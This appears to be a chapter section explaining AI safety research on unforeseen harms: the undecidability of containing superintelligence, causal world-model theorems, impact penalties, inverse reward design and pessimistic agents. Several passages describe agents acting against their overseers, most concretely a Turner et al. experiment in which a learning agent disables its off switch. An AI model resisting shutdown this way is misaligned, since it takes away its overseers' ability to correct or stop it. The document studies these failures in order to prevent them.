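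Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had a harmful effect that took decades to discover. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues announced them in 1930 as a replacement for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Midgley inhaled the gas in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable, and he was right. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

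More tests in kitchens would not have revealed the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer, because it happens many kilometres up and builds over decades. Molina and Rowland predicted the loss of ozone before anyone had observed it, because they had identified the mechanism and could work out its effects from laboratory chemistry and a model of the atmosphere. But their model left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles, so the ozone hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985 came as a surprise.

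### Why no program can check every program for harm

An agent might want to check that a piece of software or another machine will do no harm before running or building it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no general procedure can do this. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

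Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker always finishes and always determines correctly whether a program will harm people on a given input.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, with no access to the outside world, and then does something that definitely harms people.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if $T$ stops, so it harms people exactly when $T$ stops on $I$.
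4. By applying the checker to the new program, one could determine whether $T$ stops on $I$. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. More data or a faster computer would not change this.

However, the proof rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker could still be right about some programs and answer "don't know" about the rest, and an agent could run only those proved harmless. This doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to block harmful programs and allow all others. But refusing some harmless programs makes an agent less useful, not dangerous.

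The paper's own example shows how much people can do without a general method. "Busy beavers" are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, and no procedure can identify them all. In 2016, nobody knew the record for programs with five states, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but had not been proved to. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

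Engineers also verify programs that have practical uses. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling, but they argue that verification works only for very restricted programs and can't help with a superintelligent machine, which would take the state of the world as its input and work on problems like epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but it is a judgment about how useful a restricted agent could be, and the theorem doesn't establish it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) likewise objects that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on safety.

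The theorem also leaves out the difficulty that caused the other failures. It assumes that the harmful step definitely harms people, so the only open question is whether the program will reach it. In the living room, the robot may be able to prove that its program will keep it on the short route past the table, but that proof doesn't help with the loose floorboard on that route.

### What an agent that adapts well must have learned

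There is also a mathematical argument for optimism. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies what affects what, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened.

A simple example shows how behaviour can reveal a model. Suppose a robot earns 1 for correctly reporting whether a floorboard is loose and 0 for a wrong report. The board is loose with probability $p$. Someone then tells the robot that a prankster will loosen the board with probability $r$ and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that the board is loose becomes $r + (1-r)p$, and the best report switches from "firm" to "loose" when this passes one half. If the robot switches at $r = 0.375$, an observer can calculate that $p =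 0.2$.

A robot that wrongly believed $p$ was 0.001 would keep reporting "firm" until $r$ was almost 0.5. Just before it switched, it would be right 40% of the time, when it could have been right 60% of the time. So an agent that does almost as well as possible for every value of $r$ can't be far wrong about $p$.

Richens and Everitt's proof covers everything that affects the agent's reward, including things the agent never observes directly. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to know what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

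An agent with a perfect reward function that met the theorem's conditions would have to know what causes dirty rugs and injured sleepers, because everything its designers care about affects its reward. An agent rewarded only for speed could meet the same conditions without learning anything about rugs.

But this result holds only under strict conditions. The agent has to do well under every mixture of certain simple changes to every variable in its environment, and someone has to tell it what has changed. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent's decision can affect its reward but must not affect its surroundings, which fits a doctor making a diagnosis better than a robot pushing a box. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its model may be slightly wrong and lack weak causal links.

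The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, only that any such agent would have a good model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, she must already know how the treatment affects their diseases.

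Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. The agent's success rate on each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate. From the agent's choices, an observer can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

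$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Savage's theorem, by comparison, shows only that a consistent agent behaves as if it had some world model, which could be false.

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.06 for an event with a probability of 0.2. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the bound. The bound falls below 0.001 only if the agent can handle goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn about rare transitions. This matters for safety because a rare accident can outweigh all the benefits of a plan, and a maximising agent tends to favour plans whose dangers it underestimates.

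The 2025 theorem also assumes an ergodic environment, where no action can permanently cut the agent off from other states. Its proof relies on goals that require the agent to return to the same state and take the same action many times, which is impossible if the action is irreversible. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable agent understands the dangers that matter most, which are the irreversible ones.

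Other researchers have since removed several of the restrictions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the causal theorem to agents whose actions change their surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the requirement that someone tell the agent what has changed, so the agent must rely on its memory of what it has seen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state, and assumes they are competent at far fewer goals.

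Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tasks, which is more realistic than requiring it to do well at every one. Richens and colleagues had already recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. But Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent learns distinctions its tasks never test. If none of the tasks involves a loose floorboard, an agent can do well at all of them without knowing that floorboards come loose.

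## Whether caution can be written into the reward

If a reward function lets a robot carry a box past a vase with a one-in-five chance of breaking it, perhaps the reward function wasn't perfect. The designers could have made it penalise risk, irreversible changes or large changes of any kind. The robot might then have stayed away from the table even without knowing about the loose floorboard.

Some reward function would keep the robot off that floorboard. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any fixed rule assigning one action to each state, some reward function makes that rule the best policy. The designers could deduct 1,000 points whenever the robot steps on the loose board, but they would have to know about the board first, and then they could mend it instead. If "perfect" means whatever reward would have prevented the accident, a perfect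 reward is enough by definition, but this doesn't help designers who have no more information than the robot.

The objection is more useful if designers can penalise drastic or risky actions in general, without knowing what might go wrong. Several research groups have tried to design such penalties.

### Penalties on impact

An agent that has to cross a room should walk around a vase, even if this takes longer, while an agent that has to make an omelette should break the eggs. Both a broken vase and a broken egg are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would also ban omelettes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

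$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ has moved from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking into the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

Their measure of distance is relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states:

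$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y} \max\big(\rho(s', y) - \rho(s, y),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of states, and $\rho(x, y)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot can stand in 10 places in a room with two vases, each of which is intact or broken. That makes 40 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 10, and the penalty is 0.75. In an earlier approach, the penalty depended only on whether the robot could still return to the baseline. That penalty is the maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

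The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid games, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives. But in a moving car, doing nothing leads to a crash that spills any coffee on board, so an agent that spilled the coffee itself would not be penalised for it.

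### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ besides its real one. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

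$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the other goals. The denominator scales that change, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, partly so that the agent has no incentive to disable its off switch. Disabling it would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal.

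In the living room, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, to keep the vase intact and to keep the lamp lit. Each is worth 100 to a robot that does nothing. Treat each route as a single action, and suppose the designers forgot to mention the vase, so the short route is worth 6 and the long one 3. If the robot expects the vase to break with probability $q$ on the short route, the vase goal falls to $100(1-q)$ and the lamp goal stays at 100. The fraction is $100q/200$, or $q/2$. With $\lambda = 40$, the penalty is $20q$:

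| Probability of breaking the vase, according to the robot | Short route with the penalty | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14 | 3 | long |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | long |
| 0.001 | 5.98 | 3 | short |

In the first two rows, the penalty compensates for the designers' mistake. In the last row, the robot is wrong about the floorboard and the penalty is almost zero.

The auxiliary goals don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one game five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. Spilling paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

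### Results in SafeLife

SafeLife, introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), is a larger test of such penalties. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns are often in the way. Disturbing them doesn't affect the reward, but the researchers score how much the agent does so.

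Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. When the agent had to remove patterns in an otherwise static world, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum, but performance on the task fell from 0.76 to 0.70. In a world where yellow cells kept growing at random, a penalty of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. In a third test, where the agent only had to find an exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% and didn't reduce the damage.

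*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers recorded what it observed. They trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how its actions affected this reward, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

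| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects by 61% without losing reward in a world where cells appear at random, which is a good result given that it contains no information about green cells. That result came from levels the agents had trained on, but in a separate test where every episode used a new level, some versions still did much less damage than PPO. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also had to be set carefully, because agents stopped moving altogether when it was too high.

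These experiments tested whether a penalty can make up for a reward function that leaves something out. In 2019, Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted $\lambda$ as the designers' belief about how wrong the reward function might be. On that interpretation, $\lambda$ should be zero for a perfect reward function. A designer could still use the penalty to express doubt about the agent's predictions, but that was not its purpose.

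### Effects that the agent does not predict

Suppose the robot has both a perfect reward function and the penalty. The short route is then worth $6 - 100q - 20q$, and the robot prefers it whenever $q$ is below 2.5%, compared with 3% without the penalty. The penalty therefore changes the robot's choice only if its estimate of the danger lies between 2.5% and 3%. Its estimate for the loose floorboard was 0.1%, so it still walks past the table.

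A stronger penalty could change this, but the combined weight on the vase would have to exceed 3,000, thirty times what the vase is worth. The robot would then also give up 3 points to avoid dangers that really do have a one in a thousand chance of happening, where the expected loss is only 0.1 points. Exaggerating every predicted harm works only if the agent's underestimates aren't too large, and it makes the agent worse at tasks where its predictions are accurate.

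The experiments contain similar gaps. Krakovna and colleagues' agent learned from its own moves which states it could reach, and it treated a state as unreachable until it had found a way there. Destroying access to a state it had never visited therefore incurred no penalty. The agent also treated a state it had just entered for the first time as a dead end until it found a way out, which produced a large penalty, but only after it had entered the state.

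In 2019, Turner and colleagues found a related failure in a game where the agent could disable its off switch only during the first two steps. A version of the agent that planned with a perfect model of the game left the switch alone, but a version without a model disabled it because it compared the effects of its action over only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling the switch prevents a shutdown, so it is worth 250. But the agent compared disabling the switch with idling for one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so it calculated a difference of only 1. The SafeLife paper likewise warns that an agent's actions may have distant effects that its learned values don't include, and that it can still make serious mistakes during training.

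*Negative side effects*, a handbook entry, objects that many side effects are unknown during training, so designers can't include them in a penalty. This doesn't fully follow, because a penalty based on reachable states or random goals doesn't need a list of side effects. The agent still needs to predict that an action will change something, but it doesn't need to know why the change would be bad.

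A penalty on large changes can prevent an unforeseen effect that accompanies a large foreseen one. A robot moving a table may not detect that the lamp's cable is caught on it, but it can predict that the table and several other objects will move. The penalty discourages the move and so keeps the lamp plugged in. It would also have counted against the Castle Bravo test, whose designers expected a yield of six megatons even though they underestimated it. It would have done little to prevent the use of CFCs, since replacing one gas in a refrigerator with another looked like a small change.

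A penalty can also create a margin of safety. Skalse and Abate suggest telling an agent to avoid unsafe states and any state from which it could quickly enter one. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator may underestimate the danger of going near unsafe states. A robot with this instruction would keep its distance from the vase because it could easily knock the vase over from nearby. It wouldn't need to know about the floorboard, though it would still need to know that vases break.

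Such caution can also discourage useful actions, because many of them have large effects. *Worrying about the Vase*, a blog post, quotes an example in which an agent builds a house for a homeless family. The agent shouldn't demolish the neighbours' houses for materials, but its designers do want the large effect on the family's life. The post suggests listing the permitted changes, so that an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities instead of harm. This works only if the agent notices when its action will cause an unlisted change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also consider impact penalties promising against some side effects but see important unsolved problems.

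### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers can also make an agent cautious by having it treat its reward function as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows the function exactly as written may drive through lava.

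Their robot instead treats the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ contains the weights she stated for each kind of terrain and $w^*$ the weights she really wants, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the path a robot would take through the training environment if it followed $\tilde w$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts how much of each terrain lies on that path, and $\beta$ is how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde w$. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every path and the true weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The robot therefore learns a lot about the weights on dirt and grass, but remains as unsure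 about the weight on lava as it was at the start.

It also needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose a direct path is worth 10 before counting the one square of lava it crosses, and a detour is worth 8. The robot considers weights of −9, 0 and 9 for lava equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead judges each path by the worst weight it considers possible. The direct path then scores 1, so the robot takes the detour.

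In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when it had no sensor for lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the label could hide that a square was unusual. The robot also avoids good surprises, such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold.

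This method helps the coffee-making robot that never encountered a vase in training, because the robot would treat the score of a broken vase as unknown. But a robot with a perfect reward function isn't uncertain about scores, and the method doesn't make it uncertain about its predictions. Suppose the robot in the living room considers every possible penalty for a broken vase up to 1,000. It still multiplies the worst penalty by its estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the vase, so the short route scores 5 and the robot walks past the table. The method may help by accident if the robot avoids unfamiliar terrain where its predictions would also have been wrong, but not when the danger looks familiar.

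### What a Markovian reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, can't express some kinds of caution. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action.

An agent can choose either a certain reward of 5 or a 50% chance of 11. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so a standard agent takes it, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists often represent such caution by applying a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to the total reward. The certain option is then worth $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and the gamble $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. To make a standard agent behave this way, the designer would need a second reward function whose totals are the square roots of the first one's.

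No such function exists in general. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the discounted totals under two Markovian reward functions that rank every conceivable course of events in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma \geq 0.5$, then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$. Multiplying all totals by a constant or adding a constant doesn't change an agent's attitude to risk, so the second reward function can't make the agent more cautious. The square root shows why. Leaving discounting aside, a reward of 5 should add 2.24 to the total if it comes first, but only about 0.93 if the agent already has 5. A Markovian reward gives the same number both times, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has already collected.

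A second result concerns what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the start. Suppose a robot goes through a door that closes behind it, and the door locks in one house but not in another. If the state records only the robot's position and that the door is closed, a Markovian reward must be the same in both houses, even though the robot has broken the instruction only in the house where the door locked.

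Designers who know the house can write a suitable reward by hand, with a penalty for going through the door that locks. Skalse and Abate prove that this is always possible for a known environment. But if the task really depends on how the environment works, no single reward function expresses it in every environment. They also note that work on side effects is naturally modal, meaning that it concerns what could happen as well as what does. Two methods from that work, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, base their penalties on what the agent could still do after each action, so the agent has to calculate those penalties from its own world model. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that the door will stay unlocked, the robot calculates no penalty for going through it.

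These theorems are about ranking all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. Skalse and Abate consider this the right test because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. The theorems don't show that cautious agents are impossible, and Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that can already handle some risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

### Rewards for beliefs and histories

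The best counter-argument is that a reward doesn't have to be Markovian. Skalse and Abate describe an exception to their result about risk. If the environment branches like a tree, with only one way to reach each state, the state shows everything that happened before, and a reward function can express any attitude to risk in the total reward. Designers can create this structure by including the agent's whole history in the state. The reward could then depend on whether the agent has tried an action before. It could also depend on the agent's beliefs, for example through a penalty for acting when it is unsure of the result.

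Such a penalty can work very well. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, a penalty of 10 on every novel plan would almost always keep the agent from picking a worthless one, as a correct prior did, but it would not improve the agent's predictions.

Designers can put caution into a reward, but the reward then no longer scores outcomes alone. Imagine two robots that each carry a box past a vase on a table without breaking it, though only the first checked the floor beforehand. A reward that scored outcomes perfectly would give both robots the same score, apart from any difference for the time spent checking. To penalise the second robot for recklessness, the reward has to take account of what each robot knew.

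The penalty then depends on the quality of that knowledge. The robot in the living room was confident that the risk was one in a thousand, so a penalty for uncertainty would have been tiny. A penalty for novelty might have worked, but only if its designers had counted crossing a floorboard with a heavy box as a different action from crossing it without one. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. If a novel plan appears to earn 1 per step forever, it looks worth 100, and a penalty of 10 won't stop the agent from trying it. A penalty of 100 would stop it, but would also prevent it from discovering plans that really are that good.

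## Assuming the worst about untried actions

Designers can leave the reward function alone and change what the agent does when it isn't sure how the world works. A standard agent averages over all the world models it considers possible, while a pessimistic agent judges each policy by the worst result that any plausible model predicts.

### How a pessimistic agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a set of world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes results. At every step, it does the following:

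1. It ranks the world models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share $b$.
3. It calculates what each policy is worth in each of these models and scores the policy by the lowest figure.
4. It follows the policy with the highest score.

Rewards run from 0 to 1. If even the best policy scores 0, the agent lets a mentor choose the action, because every option might be worth nothing. The agent also defers to the mentor at random, and does so more often when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent would.

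Suppose an agent has three world models and can choose between a novel action and a familiar one:

| World model | Probability | Value of the novel action | Value of the familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

The novel action has an expected value of 0.874, so a standard agent takes it. A pessimistic agent with $b = 0.95$ keeps models A and B, which together have a probability of 0.98. The novel action's worst case is then 0.8, so this agent takes it too. With $b = 0.99$, the agent must also keep model C. The novel action's worst case drops to 0, so the agent takes the familiar action.

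If $b$ is too low, a pessimistic agent can be more reckless than a standard agent, which averages over its models. Suppose rewards could be negative and model C valued the novel action at −100. The action's expected value would be about −1.1, so the standard agent would refuse it. The pessimistic agent with $b = 0.95$ would still take it, because the cut-off excludes model C however terrible its prediction is.

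For pessimism to help, the agent must also have a separate world model for the possibility that it is wrong. The robot in the living room estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident on the short route. If it has a single world model in which every crossing carries that risk, the short route is worth 5.9 in the worst case as well as on average, and the robot takes it whatever $b$ is. But the average risk would be the same if the robot gave 99.5% probability to a model in which the floor is sound and 0.5% to a model with a loose board and a one-in-five chance of an accident. In that case, with $b$ at 0.995 or more, the robot keeps the loose-board model, in which the short route is worth −14, and takes the long route.

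### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens. They call this the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, and the probability that it holds for the agent's whole life is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-b}{c\,w}$$

Here $w$ is the prior probability of the true world model, and $c$ depends on the event. The event can be anything that a program with limited time and memory could detect from the agent's history and next action. The designers don't need to describe the event or know that it is dangerous.

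The proof uses an altered copy of the true world model. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until the event happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Anything the agent observes before the event is equally likely under both models, so the ratio of the models' probabilities stays at its initial value, $c$.

As long as the agent keeps the doctored copy among its plausible models, any policy that causes the event scores 0. The agent then prefers a policy with a higher score or, if there isn't one, hands over to the mentor. It can drop the copy only if the copy's probability falls to $1-b$ or below, which requires the true model's probability to fall to $(1-b)/c$ or below. Bayes' rule makes this unlikely. For example, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred. The same reasoning with other numbers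 gives the bound.

A strong guarantee needs extreme pessimism. Suppose that $c = 0.001$ and $w = 0.000001$. For the bound to reach 99%, $1-b$ can be at most

$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.000001 = 10^{-11}$$

The agent must then plan for the worst case over models that together hold all but one part in a hundred billion of its belief. At $b = 0.99$, which was enough for the agent with three models, the bound is a large negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

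Cohen and Hutter reply that $w$ "is less of a bother than it appears". The agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time, which would raise the true model's probability before the agent made any choices of its own. If that probability rose to 0.1, $1-b$ could be as large as $10^{-6}$. But watching the mentor does not help with $c$, because the doctored copy and the original predict the same observations until the event happens.

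The value of $c$ depends on how much the prior favours simple models. A common choice halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its program. If describing the event takes ten extra bits, $c$ is about 0.001. If it takes a hundred, roughly the length of twelve typed characters, $c$ is about $10^{-30}$. The theorem therefore works best for events that take few extra bits to describe in a program that already simulates the world. Some disasters may be that easy to describe, but others won't be.

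### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

The proof does not depend on the event being bad. The doctored copy could also predict zero reward after the first time the robot opens a window or finds a quicker route. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore avoids these events too, until a mentor has caused them. Cohen and Hutter include this in their result, proving that, with the same high probability, unprecedented events are useless to the agent by its own pessimistic estimates.

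The agent's safety also depends on how safely the mentor acts. Suppose the mentor carries a heavy box over the loose floorboard once, with an 80% chance that nothing breaks. Crossing that board with a load now has a precedent, and this rules out any doctored copy that predicted disaster after the first crossing. The robot may then copy the mentor and break the vase on its own crossing. The theorem still covers other events, such as the first broken vase, but their values of $c$ may be much smaller.

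Even so, the agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether it would as $b$ approached 1, and found a counterexample. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer would eventually become 99% sure that a fair coin isn't making the choices, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

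The precedent theorem applies to that event as well, so with $b$ close enough to 1, one of the mentor's own flips is probably what finally convinces the observer. The agent has already nearly convinced the observer by choosing heads, which has plenty of precedents, and the mentor unintentionally does the rest. This is harmless with a coin, and even useful, since heads gives a higher reward. But the theorem restricts only the agent's own action at the moment of the event. It doesn't prevent an agent from gradually creating a situation in which an innocent action by the mentor causes a disaster.

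The theorem also requires that the true world model be among those the agent considers. If it isn't, $w$ is 0 and the bound is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every model that a computer program could simulate, which makes the assumption quite mild. But then $w$ is tiny, and no computer could carry out the agent's calculations. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models, which is the kind of set most likely to omit the true one. Pessimism therefore deals well with harms whose probability the world model underestimates, unless the model gives them no probability at all.

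Cohen and Hutter still expect a pessimistic agent to be useful. In an informal appendix to "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism", they argue that a 99% pessimistic agent would act on any pattern in its observations if it was sufficiently sure the pattern was real, and that people very often miss such patterns. Their theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually does about as well as its mentor or better, with no limit on how long this takes.

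### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an ordinary average. Real rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is also possible, where $L$ is large. It never receives one. After a long period of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour doesn't lead to $-L$, but it can't be equally confident about novel behaviour. Because its rewards are already good, the agent expects that trying something new could improve them only slightly and might lead to a large loss.

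In the three-model example, let $L$ be 100 and let model C predict $-100$ for the novel action. The average is then about −1.1, so the agent chooses the familiar action, and no cut-off can make it overlook model C. A mentor takes over if the best available policy has an expected value of −1 or less.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. They describe the earlier safety bound as looser because it also depends on the environment's complexity. They also prove how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the 2020 paper could not do.

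However, the agent learns by giving its mentors control at random times, and under the theorem's schedule these handovers become less frequent very slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the random handovers alone leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. The agent is also based on AIXI and, like AIXI, could not be run exactly on any computer. And it still avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, since $-L$ is equally hard to rule out in both cases.

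### Pessimism in training on fixed data

Worst-case methods in reinforcement learning are much older than these agents. Cohen and Hutter trace one to Matthias Heger, who proposed in 1994 that an agent should maximise the lowest return it could possibly get. In experiments published in 2003, Chris Gaskett found that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. Later methods considered only worst cases within some margin of error, but they assumed the agent knew every transition probability to within that margin. Cohen and Hutter object that to know this much, an agent would have to observe every kind of failure, including those it is supposed to avoid.

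An agent that learns from recorded data can instead use a different margin for each action, depending on how much data it has. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the results of any action vary with a standard deviation of 5, and that the agent subtracts two standard errors from each average:

| Action | Recorded trials | Average result | Margin | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
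| Rare | 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Untried | 0 | none | unlimited | lowest possible value |

The agent chooses the common action even though the rare one has the higher average. If the rare action had 100 trials and the same average, the margin would shrink to 1 and the agent would choose the rare action.

A short argument shows why this works. Let $V(\pi)$ be the real value of a policy, $m(\pi)$ its margin, and $L(\pi)$ the estimate after subtracting the margin. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the real value. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate, then for any other policy $\pi$

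$$V(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; L(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; L(\pi) \;\geq\; V(\pi) - 2m(\pi)$$

The agent therefore does almost as well as any policy that the data cover thoroughly. It may miss a good policy that the data cover badly, but its mistakes about untried actions can't lead it to choose one. An agent that maximises the raw averages lacks this protection from the optimizer's curse.

BCQ follows a cruder version of this rule by mostly choosing actions that resemble those in its data. Its success is good experimental evidence for pessimism, although the experiments used games and simulated robots, where failure did little harm.

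Fixed data also make overcaution permanent. If the rare action really is worth 12, the agent loses 2 every time it chooses the common one, and it never collects the trials that would correct its estimate. The margins measure only a shortage of data. Like a penalty for novelty, they help the robot only if it treats crossing the floor with a heavy box as a different action from crossing it without one.

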